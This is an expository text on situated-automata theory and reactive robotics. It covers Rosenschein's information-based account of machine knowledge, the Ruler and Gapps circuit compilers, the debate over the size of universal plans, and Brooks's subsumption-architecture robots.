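If part a carries the information p and part b carries q, the pair carries "p and q", and adding another part never removes information. Rosenschein calls this property spatial monotonicity. For example, with at most one slip per lap, a register value of 1 narrows the possibilities to cells 0 and 1, and a sensor reading of 0 narrows them to cells 1, 2 and 3, so together they leave only cell 1. The designer can therefore develop parts separately and combine them without rechecking what information each one carries.

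The intersection is between sets of moments, so it can exclude cells that comparing lists of cells would leave open. Suppose the wheels never slip, but the robot may start at any cell, with 0 in the register. The count can be wrong until the robot first passes cell 0, so a register value of 2 is compatible with cells 0, 2 and 3. Suppose the machine also has a bit that starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 after the first reading of 1. The bit can be on at any cell. But if the bit is on and the register holds 2, the robot must be at cell 2, because the register can be wrong only before the bit turns on.

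Fagin and colleagues use the term "implicit knowledge" for what a group's members could infer by pooling everything they know. This is the same idea as the content of a compound location. They found that the properties of implicit knowledge depend on what kind of system the members make up.

### A designer's tool

The ring robot's knowledge, like the mower's, is external, and only the designer reasons with it. Fagin and colleagues warned that this reasoning can go wrong in ways that are not apparent from S5.

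Their example has two robots, Alice and Bob, who observe the world and then exchange honest messages. Let p be "it is raining in San Francisco". Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is not raining and Bob doesn't know that it isn't. S5 permits this state of knowledge, but robots of this kind can never be in it. Suppose it is not raining. Bob could then send the message "I don't know p", and Alice would work out that p is false. The two would have discovered just by talking something that neither had any knowledge of beforehand, which is impossible. So it must be raining, and since Alice could run through the same argument, she would know that it is. This contradicts the assumption that she does not know whether p is true.

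They can if p is "the line between us is working". Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that the line works, while Alice cannot tell whether her message arrived. She knows that if the line were down, Bob could not know it, because silence might only mean that she had sent nothing. The earlier argument ruled out this state by assuming that Bob could send his message whether or not p was true, but here whether messages arrive depends on whether p is true.

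Forgetting has a similar effect. If Bob never forgets that p is true but may forget that it is false, two messages can put Alice in that state as well. She first learns that Bob knows whether p is true, and later that he doesn't know p to be false. She then cannot tell whether p is true or Bob has forgotten that it is false.

Fagin and colleagues proved a theorem based on these stories. They assumed that components never forget, that the environment determines which starting states each component can have, independently of the others, and that the environment does not affect later transitions. Under these assumptions, S5 is incomplete for pooled knowledge, and an extra axiom holds: if the pooled information rules out a state of the environment, some single component's information already rules it out. If any one of the three assumptions is dropped, S5 is complete again.

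Situated automata usually violate the theorem's assumption about memory. A component that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory, so Fagin and colleagues treat a finite-state machine as the standard example of a machine that forgets. The ring register keeps no count of laps, and its transitions also depend on the environment through the sensor. The theorem does not apply directly to the ring, because the model holds the environment fixed during each run and a robot's position changes. Still, the extra bit shows the same sort of exception, since the pair excluded cells that neither part excluded alone. A designer who assumed that every pooled fact must already be present in one component would have missed that extra information.

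### Does everything carry information?

By this definition, a stone carries information. If it is warm only when the sun has shone on it, its warmth carries the information that the sun has shone. Almost anything correlates with something, so the definition may seem too broad to be a useful definition of knowledge.

Israel accepts that the basic kind of meaning lies in regularities between types of state and needs neither minds nor symbols, so even a hydrangea can carry information, though it has no psychology. For animals and robots he adds the control state, which carries information and also causes behaviour. In his example, a pattern of light on a frog's eyes carries information about both the direction and the distance of a fly, but only the direction governs how the frog turns its head and shoots out its tongue. A theorist explaining the frog's behaviour therefore has a reason to pick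 out direction. Israel also takes purpose into account, since the frog needs to eat and the pattern usually comes from a fly.

The ring robot needs an addition of this kind. In its single history without slips, "the robot is at cell 2" and "the number of ticks since the start leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4" are true at the same moments. They are therefore the same proposition by Rosenschein's definition, and nothing in M or K favours one description over the other. But if the robot drops a parcel whenever the register holds 2, and there is a chute at cell 2, the robot's position explains why the parcels land in the chute, while the tick count explains this only through the position.

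This reply narrows the objection but doesn't remove it. A thermostat's bimetallic strip is also a control state, and perhaps a float valve is too. Rosenschein could accept this, because he wanted a relation that a designer could establish and then rely on, and the relation is just as useful if stones have it too. But it is a problem for anyone who wants K to distinguish machines that represent the world from machines that don't. Other definitions of representation add conditions to make that distinction.

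### Does the machine know too much?

Under the second axiom, the register carries every logical consequence of the information it carries. No reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. Fagin and colleagues note that this is partly why philosophers have rejected S5 for human knowledge, but they regard the axiom as uncontroversial for the external notion of knowledge, because that notion doesn't attribute any reasoning to the machine.

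The reply is sound, but K does not distinguish information that the rest of the machine can use from information that it cannot. Suppose a register holds the number of tiles on a floor, and the number is 4,294,967,297. The register carries the information that the tiles would fill 641 equal rows, because 641 is the number's smallest prime factor. A part of the robot that needs the number of rows still has to compute it. Rosenschein treated this as a problem of translation, which means turning a value at one location into a value at another that expresses the same content, or as much of it as the second location can express. For finite machines some circuit can always do this, but the size it needs depends on the codes that the two locations use. The problem of omniscience therefore returns as an engineering question about circuits.

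The rule that anything proved is also carried leads to an odder result. If no history in W contains a slip, "the wheels never slip" is true at every moment, so every location carries it, including the register, the sensor and a screw in the robot's casing, though none of them can detect a slip. This knowledge is the designer's own assumption, attributed to the machine. A list of what a register "knows" can therefore mislead unless the reader also has a list of the constraints and discounts everything that follows from them alone.

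### Can the machine be wrong?

According to the third axiom, K(a, p) implies p. By this definition the register cannot be wrong, although one would naturally call it wrong if the ring robot slipped and the register held 2 at cell 1. If the slip belongs to a possible history, the value 2 never carried the information that the robot was at cell 2, even when the robot had not slipped. If it doesn't, the designer's W left out something that happens, and every conclusion drawn from W is in doubt.

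Part of the answer is to distinguish two meanings. The designer intends the value 2 to mean that the robot is at cell 2, but the value actually carries M(2), calculated over the histories that can really occur. The intended meaning can be false at a given moment, and the register is then wrong by the designer's standard. Rosenschein proves that his circuits keep the two meanings in agreement, but the proof assumes veridical inputs, which means that whatever the designer takes a sensor reading to mean is true. A faulty sensor violates this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds, even though the logic is unaffected.

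Israel allows for error in another way. He ties content to regularities that hold in normal conditions, so a state that occurs in abnormal conditions can have false content. A red hydrangea in a freak environment is an example, but he calls its falsity sterile because it has no further effect. Error matters when it affects behaviour, as when a frog facing two or three scattered flies strikes at a point between them and goes hungry. This account is closer to how people talk about mistakes, but it requires someone to say which conditions count as normal, and that may be in dispute for a robot in a new building.

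Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, tried a third remedy, which was to make the correlation between the state and the world probabilistic. Rosenschein and Kaelbling summarise this work in the 1990 report. Suppose the ring robot's wheels slip on 1% of ticks, independently of each other. Over a long run, the robot will be at cell 2 on about 98.9% of the ticks when the register holds 2. The register can then be a good guide to position even though it is occasionally wrong.

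Their difficulty was that probabilities are not monotonic. A condition can be very likely given the state of one component but very unlikely given the states of the others as well. In the ring, for example, about six times in every ten thousand that the register holds 2, two slips have thrown the count off so far that the robot is back at cell 0 and the sensor reads 1. Cell 2 is almost certain given the register alone, but impossible given both the register and the sensor. With strict information, the sensor could only have narrowed down what the register already guaranteed. With probabilities, a designer who has analysed only the register may have to withdraw the conclusion when someone connects another part.

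Rosenschein and Irani responded with an approach based on what they called stable probabilities. The designer asserts bounds on how probable a proposition is, given partial information about the machine's state. Their prototype tool, written in the programming language Prolog, used such assertions to derive circuits part by part. The summary gives no measurements, so it is hard to judge how tight the bounds were on a real robot. Before relying on 98.9%, the designer has to consider what else in the machine might bear on the robot's position. For the ring robot, it would be safer to state the bound for the case where the register holds 2 and the sensor reads 0.

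### Whose content is it?

Even if the probabilities raise no problems, a philosophical objection remains. Bickhard (1998) argues in *Whither Representation?* that correspondences cannot supply content at all. He directs his argument at a whole family of theories and does not mention Rosenschein, but it clearly applies to a definition of information as correlation.

Bickhard's model case is Morse code. Dots and dashes stand for letters only for someone who already knows the dots and dashes, the letters and the pairing between them. The same is true of natural correspondences: a stream of neutrinos "represents" fusion in the sun only to a physicist who has the concept of fusion. In each case the content comes from a user or designer who already had it. Bickhard denies that this regress can end in evolution or innate ideas. He argues that since there was no representational content at the Big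 Bang and there is some now, content must have emerged from something that lacked it.

He proposes that it emerges in a system that chooses its actions by anticipating their results. The system indicates to itself that an action would lead to a certain internal outcome, carries out the action and checks whether the outcome occurs. If it doesn't, the indication was false, and the system can detect this without an observer.

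Part of the charge against Rosenschein's theory is fair, because the designer chose the phrase "cell 2" and chose to mention cells rather than ticks. But the correlation doesn't depend on the designer. Without the designer or the diagrams, the register would still hold 2 only when the robot is at cell 2, as long as the wheels don't slip. Bickhard can fairly say that this makes no difference to the robot. After a slip, the next reading of 1 corrects the register, but no part of the circuit detects the error.

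Adding another bit, which turns on whenever the register holds 0 and the sensor reads 0, gives the robot an internal signal that an expected reading has failed to arrive. Without slips, the bit stays off, because the register reaches 0 just as the robot reaches cell 0. After a slip at cell 1, 2 or 3, it comes on. A designer could use this signal to make the robot stop, or go round again more slowly. Rosenschein's definition covers the new bit, because the bit, when on, carries the information that the wheels have slipped, provided that the robot started correctly and the sensor works. But the definition also applied to the robot before anyone added the bit, and for Bickhard that robot had no content of its own.

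## From a designer's specification to a circuit without symbols

The analysis of the ring robot started from a finished circuit and worked out what its register conveyed. Designers usually start from what a register should convey and need a circuit that keeps that information true. In the 1989 paper included in his report with Kaelbling, Rosenschein showed how to calculate such a circuit from a description of the sensors, the register and how the world changes. He gave most of the calculation to a compiler, which does all the symbolic work before the machine runs.

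### Calculating the next state

The calculation needs a way to get from propositions back to values. The meaning function M_a takes each value of location a to a proposition, which here is the one the designer intends. The representation function R_a goes the other way. For any proposition φ, it gives the value that a should take when φ is true, subject to one condition:

φ implies M_a(R_a(φ)).

The value may convey less than φ, but it must not convey anything that φ does not guarantee. Rosenschein also generally assumes that R_a picks the most specific value that meets this condition.

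The strongest postcondition function S describes what one tick does to the world:

S(φ) = {(w, t + 1) : φ is true at (w, t)}.

If φ is "the robot is at cell 2", then S(φ) is true exactly when the robot was at cell 2 one tick earlier. On a ring without slips, this implies that the robot is now at cell 3.

Let φ₀ describe the start. The register's initial value v₀ and its next-state function f are then

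v₀ = R_a(φ₀)

f(u, v) = R_a(S(M_in(u) ∩ M_a(v))),

where u is the sensor reading and v is the register's present value. To apply the formula for f, the designer combines what u and v mean, works out what must be true one tick later, and picks the value that expresses as much of this as the register can.

Designers rarely know φ₀ and S exactly, partly because what happens next depends on a machine they have not finished designing. Approximations are enough, as long as they never exclude anything that can happen.

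### The ring register, derived

Suppose that the ring robot's wheels never slip and that its register has five values. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 each mean that the robot is at the cell with that number, and "unknown" is compatible with any position. If the designer knows that the robot starts at cell 0, the initial value is 0. If the robot may start anywhere, φ₀ does not imply that it is at any particular cell, so the initial value is "unknown". The formula for f then determines each later value.

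| Sensor | Register | Robot's position now | Position one tick later | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unknown or 0 | cell 0 | cell 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | contradiction | contradiction | 1, by choice |
| 0 | 1 | cell 1 | cell 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | cell 2 | cell 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | cell 3 | cell 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | contradiction | contradiction | 1, by choice |
| 0 | unknown | cell 1, 2 or 3 | cell 2, 3 or 0 | unknown |

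When the register is "unknown" and the sensor reads 0, the robot cannot be at cell 0, so one tick later it cannot be at cell 1. The register has no value for "anywhere but cell 1", so R returns "unknown" and this information is lost. After three readings of 0 in a row, the robot must be arriving at cell 0, but the register stays at "unknown" until the sensor reads 1. Adding two values, "cell 2, 3 or 0" and "cell 3 or 0", would prevent the loss. The resulting seven values would fit in the three bits that five values already need, though the circuit would be more complicated.

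The contradictions arise because a reading of 1 means the robot is at cell 0, while a register value of 2, for example, means it is at cell 2. A contradiction implies everything, so R may return any of the four cells. Choosing 1 after every reading of 1 gives the reset that corrects the register after a slip. The derivation doesn't require this choice, because the designer has assumed that slips never happen. A circuit that set the register to 3 instead would satisfy the same specification, but it would not recover from a slip when the robot reached cell 0.

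Rosenschein usually codes "unknown" with a valid bit. When this bit is 0, the value conveys nothing, whatever the other bits are. The derived circuit, which has a valid bit and a two-bit count, turns the valid bit on at the first reading of 1 and leaves it on. This is the extra bit we added to the ring robot by hand earlier. The circuit needs only four two-input gates, one for the valid bit and three for the count.

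The result depends heavily on the designer's assumptions. If the wheels may slip on any tick, a robot at cell 0 may be at cell 0 or cell 1 one tick later. These assumptions don't determine a single cell, so the derived five-value register would go to "unknown" even after a reading of 1. To get a useful register, the designer would have to add values for ranges of cells or justify ruling out some of the slips.

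### Why the register stays true

Rosenschein proves by induction on time that the register's intended meaning is always true of the world. At time 0, φ₀ is true and the register holds R_a(φ₀). Since φ₀ implies M_a(R_a(φ₀)), the register's intended meaning is true at that time.

Suppose the register's meaning and the sensor's meaning are both true at time t. Then M_in(u) ∩ M_a(v) is true at t, and by the definition of S, its postcondition is true at t + 1. The circuit puts the value chosen for this postcondition in the register, and the condition on R guarantees that this value's meaning is also true at t + 1. By induction, the register's meaning is true at every later time.

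The proof uses the circuit's wiring only through the definition of f. Otherwise it relies on assumptions about the world, namely that the sensor readings are true and that φ₀ and S cover everything that can happen.

### Ruler: from sentences to gates

In Rosenschein's approach, the designer writes sentences, because M, R and S are functions on sets of entire histories and cannot be typed into a computer. The designer writes a formula for each location, with a gap for the location's value, and a list of background facts about what is true at the start, what is always true and what will be true next. The compiler then tries to prove from these facts that a formula will be true at the next tick, given what the inputs and registers mean now. When it finds a proof, it adds an expression for the corresponding value to the circuit. It may find several proofs for one register, so the designer also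 supplies a rule for combining the values.

In Rosenschein's example, a register holds a valid bit and a whole number, and the value [1, 14] means that Fred is at least 14 years old. The combining rule keeps the larger of two valid numbers, so [1, 14] and [1, 16] give [1, 16]. If the background facts include the rule that 18-year-olds can vote, the compiler turns that rule into a comparison with 18 and a check of the valid bit. The circuit contains neither Fred's name nor anything about voting. It doesn't need the name because the designer decided in advance whom the register was about. If the machine had to determine this while running, the register's values would also have to distinguish Fred from other people, such as Sam.

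Ruler was Rosenschein's prototype of such a compiler. Its language resembles Prolog, with added markers for facts about the start and about the next tick. If Ruler finds no proof for a register's initial value, it sets the valid bit to 0. A designer can stop Ruler early and still get a correct circuit, because further proofs only add information. Compiling an unrestricted language could be undecidable, so Ruler accepts only a limited kind of rule. Even then, a carelessly written program can make the search for proofs unmanageably large. Rosenschein reports that the method was tractable on several small examples of tracking and grouping objects. These results are encouraging but fall well short of a test on a whole robot.

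Kaelbling's wet-ground example, on which we based the lawnmower's register, shows how literally one has to read a specification. In the version quoted on Wooldridge's survey page, the designer tells Ruler what the rain bit means and when the ground gets wet and stays wet, then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. When that bit is off, the ground may be wet or dry, so a designer who sends the mower out whenever the bit is off is assuming the ground is dry, which the specification doesn't guarantee.

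### Goals defined as information

Ruler handles perception, which Kaelbling and Rosenschein define as the initial state and the rule for updating it. They designed another language, Gapps, for action, which they define as the mapping from that state to the outputs. Both languages generate circuits through Rex, which is closer to an ordinary programming language. Kaelbling and Rosenschein preferred separating perception from action to Brooks's method, which gave each behaviour its own sensing and acting. They thought his method helped designers avoid needless generality but led to very specific behaviours instead of parts that could combine freely.

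Gapps works with goals, and a goal might seem to need a stored sentence describing what the machine is to bring about. Kaelbling and Rosenschein avoided this by defining goals through information. Let N be a fixed top-level goal, which they call Nirvana. Then

G(x, p) = K(x, p → N).

Location x has the goal p if x carries the information that p implies N. A goal that never changes is just a specification, and they concede that attributing it to the machine is somewhat unnecessary. The definition is more useful for goals that change with the machine's state.

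It also yields a rule for subgoals. If x has the goal q and carries the information that p implies q, then x has the goal p, because p implies q and q implies N. Their example is a hungry agent with a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. Suppose that one location carries all this information, and a circuit passes only the part about the sandwich to a second location. A designer can describe this same circuit by saying either that the second location has forgotten about the apple or that it has committed itself to opening the right drawer.

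The definition allows some strange goals. The formula p → N is true whenever p is false, so a location that carries the information that p is false has p as a goal. When the ring robot's register holds 2, for instance, one of the register's goals is that the robot be at cell 0 at that moment. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledge that a contradiction is always a goal and say that only non-trivial goals interest them. This restriction is reasonable for designers, who choose which goals to calculate with, but G does not explain what it would be for a machine to want something.

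### The robot that asks for help

A Gapps programmer supplies a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. The basic goals are to perform an action now, to achieve a condition and to maintain a condition. The compiler applies the rules until it reaches actions, and produces a list of conditions, each paired with an action. An action has a separate field for each thing the machine controls, such as a wheel or the speech output, and may leave some fields unspecified.

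Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe a robot that can talk and push blocks. Its goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, get a certain block into room 3, and avoid bothering people. According to the rules, any action that keeps the robot off the walls avoids a crash, and any action with an empty speech output bothers nobody. The robot can get the block into the room by pushing it or asking a person to move it.

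The compiler first combines all three goals. Pushing sets the wheels and leaves the speech field open, so it is compatible with silence. Asking puts a request in the speech field, which must be empty for silence, so no action that serves all three goals includes asking. The compiler then drops the lowest-priority goal and combines the other two, which allows the robot to ask. Finally, it compiles only the goal of not crashing. It joins the resulting lists in that order, and the circuit outputs the action paired with the first true condition.

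The robot pushes the block silently as long as it can do so without touching a wall. If the block is in a corner, the walls occupy the space the robot would need to push from. The conditions for pushing are then false, so the first true condition is one paired with a request for help. Once somebody moves the block out of the corner, a pushing condition is true again, and the robot resumes pushing on the next tick.

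An observer would probably say that the robot tried to manage alone, saw that it couldn't, and reluctantly decided to disturb someone. This matches the specification, since the designer did rank not bothering people below moving the block, but it doesn't describe what happens in the circuit. The compiler compared the alternatives before anyone switched the robot on, so the running circuit only carries out tests in the resulting order, and it needs no record of having asked. Clancey considered the specification open to interpretation too.

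Kaelbling and Rosenschein note that the programmer does not have to anticipate every combination of conditions. The compiler still has to handle those combinations, and the circuit has to provide for them.

### How large must the circuit be?

Constant response time is always possible in principle, because a circuit two gates deep can compute any Boolean function if its gates can have any number of inputs. But Rosenschein calls the result "merely academic" when the circuit needs an exponential number of gates.

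Marcel Schoppers, another researcher on reactive robots, had introduced the term "universal plan" for a function that assigns an action to every situation the machine might encounter. Kaelbling and Rosenschein say that one can think of a Gapps program as a universal plan. In one example, the goal is to have block a on block b, and block b on block c, before time 2. The compiler works backwards from the goal and produces five rules. One of them lets the machine put block a on the table at time 0 even when it could finish the stack at once, because there is still time to put block a back on block b. Some arrangements of the three blocks have no rule because the machine cannot complete the stack from them in two moves.

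The best-known attack on universal plans came in 1989 from Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*. Suppose that a machine has n independent on-off sensors, so that there are 2ⁿ situations, and a actions, any combination of which it may take. The number of possible universal plans is

(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ).

Ginsberg then counts circuits. With two inputs and one output, there are 16 types of gate. Each gate input and each action can be connected to any of n sensors or g gates, so there are at most

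16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits with g gates. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. With 20 sensors and a single yes-or-no action, the formulas give about 31,000 gates, and with 40 sensors about 15 billion. Settling for approximate actions doesn't help much, because merely deciding whether to act at all is already a yes-or-no function of this kind.

Chapman replied that this argument is about arbitrary functions. It would equally show that vision is impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a designer can use. The ring register supports his reply. For a ring of 2²⁰ cells (over a million), the same design has 22 bits of input (a 20-bit count, a valid bit and the sensor) and needs 58 gates. By Ginsberg's count, a typical function of 22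 bits would need more than 100,000 gates to produce a single bit of output.

Ginsberg had allowed for this possibility, but he objected that Schoppers assumed such structure in the problems robots face without defending the assumption. He doubted that it was common, and gave the example of trying to stack blocks while a baby keeps moving them. He might carry two blocks at once, change the order, or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice depends on many facts, including whose baby it is. The example makes it plausible that some decisions depend on a great many sensors, but it does not show that no small circuit could make those decisions.

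Ginsberg also set the concrete challenge of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. Nils Nilsson had produced a universal plan for it, but only by assuming sensors that reported how much of the word was already in place and which block to move first. Ginsberg made a similar point about Rosenschein and Kaelbling. Their action component might contain an exact universal plan, but their perception component could do arbitrary computation on the sensor readings, perhaps including the planning itself, and deliver a signal that amounts to "take action 1 now". He was right that dividing perception from action can hide computation, but the division doesn't remove the gates that do it, so judging whether a design is practical requires counting the gates in both components.

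Chapman met the fruitcake challenge with a program called Blockhead, which copies any stack of lettered blocks at the right of the scene. It has a central circuit of 152 gates and a visual system with a few movable markers. To copy a stack, Blockhead puts a marker on any block, moves it down until it reaches the table, goes back up one block, and then jumps right until there is nothing further to the right. The marker is now on the bottom block of the model. The visual system finds another block with the same letter, and the circuit moves whatever is on top of that block to the table. Then it puts the block in place and moves the first marker up by one. Chapman showed it solving a problem with 45 blocks and says it acts correctly in every configuration.

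Chapman's other reply to Ginsberg is that the markers keep their positions from one tick to the next, so Blockhead's action depends on more than its current view. He cites a result by John Tsotsos that vision without stored state or constraints on its input would need circuitry that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, whereas with a small amount of state it grows linearly.

Blockhead is good evidence that the number of situations a controller must handle is a poor guide to its size. However, the count of 152 gates is less impressive because it excludes the visual system, which does the searching. Conceptually, that system takes an image as input, but in the program it reads the simulated blocks directly from memory. Chapman argues that its operations are general ones that the human visual system also provides, except for recognising letters, and that colours could replace the letters.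 If so, his sensing is less tailored to the task than Nilsson's, but Blockhead does not establish how much hardware a complete machine would need.

### Results on compact plans

Schoppers (1989) defended a more moderate position in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. In the abstract, he describes universal plans as stores of ready-made reactions to classes of situations, which take up more space but reduce the average time needed to select a response. He thought Ginsberg had argued for one extreme of this trade-off, and he defended using some extra space to save time. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. His original article had not claimed that preparing for all reasonably likely contingencies was impractical.

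As late as 1994, Wooldridge wrote that the theoretical limits of situated automata were not well understood. Schoppers (1994) reported in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* that stacking N blocks involves about N^N states, but that his plans grow only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, there are about 387 million states, while N³ is 729. The plans stay small because the machine binds variables to particular blocks as it runs, so one rule covers many blocks.

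Jonsson and Bäckström report in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that Bart Selman proved the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if small universal plans could always produce the shortest sequence of actions. The polynomial hierarchy is a ladder of classes of computational problems, and it is usually conjectured not to collapse. If that conjecture is right, small universal plans cannot always find the shortest sequence, even for stacking blocks. Selman's result is compatible with Blockhead's success because Blockhead clears unwanted blocks onto the table without trying to minimise its moves.

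Jonsson and Bäckström no longer required the shortest solution, only that a universal plan eventually reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. They proved that, again unless the hierarchy collapses, universal plans cannot do even this for every planning problem if both their size and their running time must grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Meeting just one of these limits is easy. A huge decision tree can give the right action quickly, and a small but slow planner can work out a complete solution at every step and output only its first action.

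The planner in their construction has to find shortest solutions, because the machine carries out only the first step of each plan before planning again. In their example of what may go wrong otherwise, the goal is to switch on p, which takes one action from any state, but the planner always proposes changing an irrelevant switch q first. The machine changes q, plans again, changes q back, and never gets to p, even though each plan would reach the goal if carried out in full.

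These theorems are about whole families of problems, so they do not show that any particular robot needs a large circuit. Assuming the usual conjecture, they imply that no compiler can always find a circuit that is small, fast and successful.

### Leaving some work until the machine runs

Kaelbling and Rosenschein propose running a planner alongside the circuit when there are too many states for exhaustive planning at compile time. The planner does a fixed amount of work on each tick and outputs either a plan or a signal that it has no answer yet. It also monitors the conditions on which its plan depends, and starts again if one of them becomes false. In Gapps, the planner counts as part of perception because its output carries information of the form "doing A, then B, then C will achieve the goal".

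In their example, a robot has to reach a room by a certain time. If it has a plan, it carries out the first step. If it has no plan, it drives toward the room when time is short and sits still until the planner finishes when there is plenty of time. If the world changes fast enough, the planner may restart forever, and the robot must rely on reactions alone. Chapman was scornful of such combinations because he thought that planning took so much computation, and reactive systems looked ahead so little, that they were useless even together. His objection applies less to the robot with a deadline, which has a tolerable action available at every tick, than to one whose reactions could do irreversible harm while it waited for a plan.

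Goals that arrive while the machine runs raise a similar problem. If there are only a few kinds of command, the designer can treat commands as perceived information and compile a response to each kind. Otherwise, the machine can apply the goal-reduction rules itself as it runs. A fixed circuit can do this if the rules are fixed and not recursive. Its depth is then the length of the longest chain of rules. If the rules are recursive, the designer must limit the depth to guarantee a response in time.

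A machine that acquires new rules as it runs, perhaps by learning, may need general-purpose machinery for reducing goals. It would then keep rules in memory and match them against its current goals, so some of the symbols in the designer's specification would now be in the machine itself. In the abstract of *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, Kaelbling argues that traditional symbolic representations are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but are sometimes the better choice. In her view, the theory lets a designer compare different ways of representing the internal state, including symbols.

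## Robots without a central model: Brooks, Agre and Chapman

Before Rosenschein's compiler could produce a circuit, the designer had to state what each register should mean. Brooks and his students wrote no such statements. They built a mechanism for one activity, tried the robot in an ordinary office, and added another mechanism once the first worked. Agre and Chapman did attach meanings to the wires of their program, but in terms that depended on what the program was doing at the time.

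### Layers, wires and timers

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) describes the subsumption architecture as a network of small finite-state machines, each with a few registers and timers. Fixed wires carry short messages, typically a number, between the machines. Each message overwrites the receiving register's contents, so a machine keeps no history unless the designer adds registers for one. A machine can change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Depending on its state, it waits for the next event, tests its registers to choose between two further states, or computes a value and sends it to a register or an output wire. Sensors write directly into some registers, and some outputs drive motors. Originally, no machine could read another's registers. A later programming language let machines share registers, but only within a single behaviour.

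The designer arranges the machines in layers, each of which links sensing to action and produces some behaviour by itself. A new layer can intervene on the wires of the layers below in two ways. Inhibition blocks the messages on an existing output wire for a short time. Suppression blocks the messages on their way to an existing input and replaces them with the new layer's messages, and the receiving machine does not detect the change of source.

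Both effects last for two ticks of the clock, and a tick is 0.04 seconds in most of the robots. A higher layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control. Suppose a lower layer sends "turn left" on every tick, and a higher layer suppresses it with "straight ahead" on ticks 3, 4 and 5. The motor receives "turn left" on ticks 1 and 2, "straight ahead" on the next three, nothing on tick 6, and "turn left" again from tick 7. The machines' clocks are not synchronised, so the real timing is slightly less exact. If the higher layer's messages stop for any reason, including a broken wire, the lower layer regains control in about a tenth of a second. A higher layer that jammed while sending would keep control indefinitely.

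These programs could be tiny. Tom and Jerry, two identical toy cars with four one-bit infrared sensors each, ran three layers on a chip with 256 gates. One layer drew the car towards anything that moved, and a lower one stopped it when something was too close in front. Together they made the car follow its target at a short distance, although neither layer contained a rule for doing so.

### An episode with Allen

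Allen, the laboratory's first robot, had sonar sensors to measure distances and an odometer to measure its own travel. A separate Lisp computer simulated its network of machines. Brooks describes three layers, which we can follow through one episode with invented figures.

The bottom layer avoids obstacles. It treats every sonar return as a repulsive force that falls off with the square of the distance, adds the forces as vectors, and moves the robot in the resulting direction if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose that Allen stands midway between a wall 2 metres ahead and another 2 metres behind, that a return from d metres produces a force of 1/d², and that the threshold is 0.2. The two forces cancel, and Allen stays where it is. A person now walks towards it from the front, hiding the wall. The net backward force is

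1/d² − 1/2²,

which passes 0.2 when the person is about 1.5 metres away. Allen then backs off. A separate reflex halts the robot if something is right in front of it while it is moving forward.

The middle layer makes Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generates a random heading and adds this, as another vector, to the repulsive forces. The sum suppresses the bottom layer's own output, but the halt reflex works as before. If the random heading points left with strength 1 and the person stands 1 metre ahead, so that the repulsion is 0.75 backwards, Allen moves left, angled about 37 degrees backwards. The middle layer now controls the steering, but its output includes the lower layer's result, which is what "subsumption" refers to.

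The top layer uses the sonar to choose a distant place and generates a heading towards it. This heading suppresses the random one and goes into the same vector sum. Suppose the place is 5 metres straight ahead. By the time Allen has gone 2 metres forward, it has also moved 1 metre to the left to avoid obstacles. The place is now 3 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right, so the top layer changes its heading to about 18 degrees right. The avoidance layer never reports the detour, so the top layer can correct for it only by reading the odometer.

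| What Allen keeps | Used by | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Latest sonar readings | Avoidance | Until the next readings |
| Random heading | Wandering | About 10 seconds |
| Direction or displacement to the chosen place | Exploring | Until the journey ends |

The last row is an inference, but the top layer could not correct for a detour without keeping something of this kind. Squirt, a still smaller robot, kept information for longer. It weighed about 50 grams, had a 1,300-byte program and hid in dark corners. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it drove in the direction the noise had come from, so its program must have stored that direction for those minutes. These robots therefore have internal state, and some of it concerns things their sensors no longer detect, but they have no common store that every layer reads and updates.

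### Herbert and Genghis

Jonathan Connell programmed Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. According to Brooks, its behaviour modules did not send messages to one another. Each module took input from sensors and sent its output to a network that selected which module controlled the motors.

The modules still worked in sequence. A laser system found objects shaped like cans and drove the robot until its arm lined up with one, but it did not signal this to the arm. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began their search when the wheels stopped turning. When the can came between the fingers, it broke an infrared beam and the hand closed. Once the hand had gripped something, the arm retracted. The only record of the task's progress was the physical state of the robot's wheels, arm and fingers. As a result, a person could hand Herbert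 a can, and the arm would retract as if the robot had found the can itself.

In Rosenschein's terms, "the wheels are still" carries the information that a can is within reach only if the robot never stops for any other reason. That background constraint is rather doubtful in a busy office. Herbert could tolerate exceptions because the arm then searched for the can with its own sensors, so a false start would only waste some movement.

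Brooks's group built Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, in layers. The first layer made it stand up, and the next made it walk without any sensing. Further layers used force sensors to adapt to rough ground and lift the legs over obstacles. Others used an inclinometer to switch off the adaptation when appropriate, and whiskers to raise the feet in time. The last two made it walk only when its infrared sensors detected a person, and then follow that person. Brooks says that his group added each ability without changing the network it had already debugged. The robot had no central record of its position or posture, or even of the position of a single leg.

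Brooks argues that his robot Genghis is sure-footed on rough ground because its control is distributed. That may be right, but he compares Genghis only with a hypothetical centralised controller.

### The argument of "Intelligence without representation"

Brooks (1991) argues in *Intelligence Without Representation* that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense a changing world, because evolution took much longer to produce movement and sensing. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he dates single-celled life to roughly 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago.

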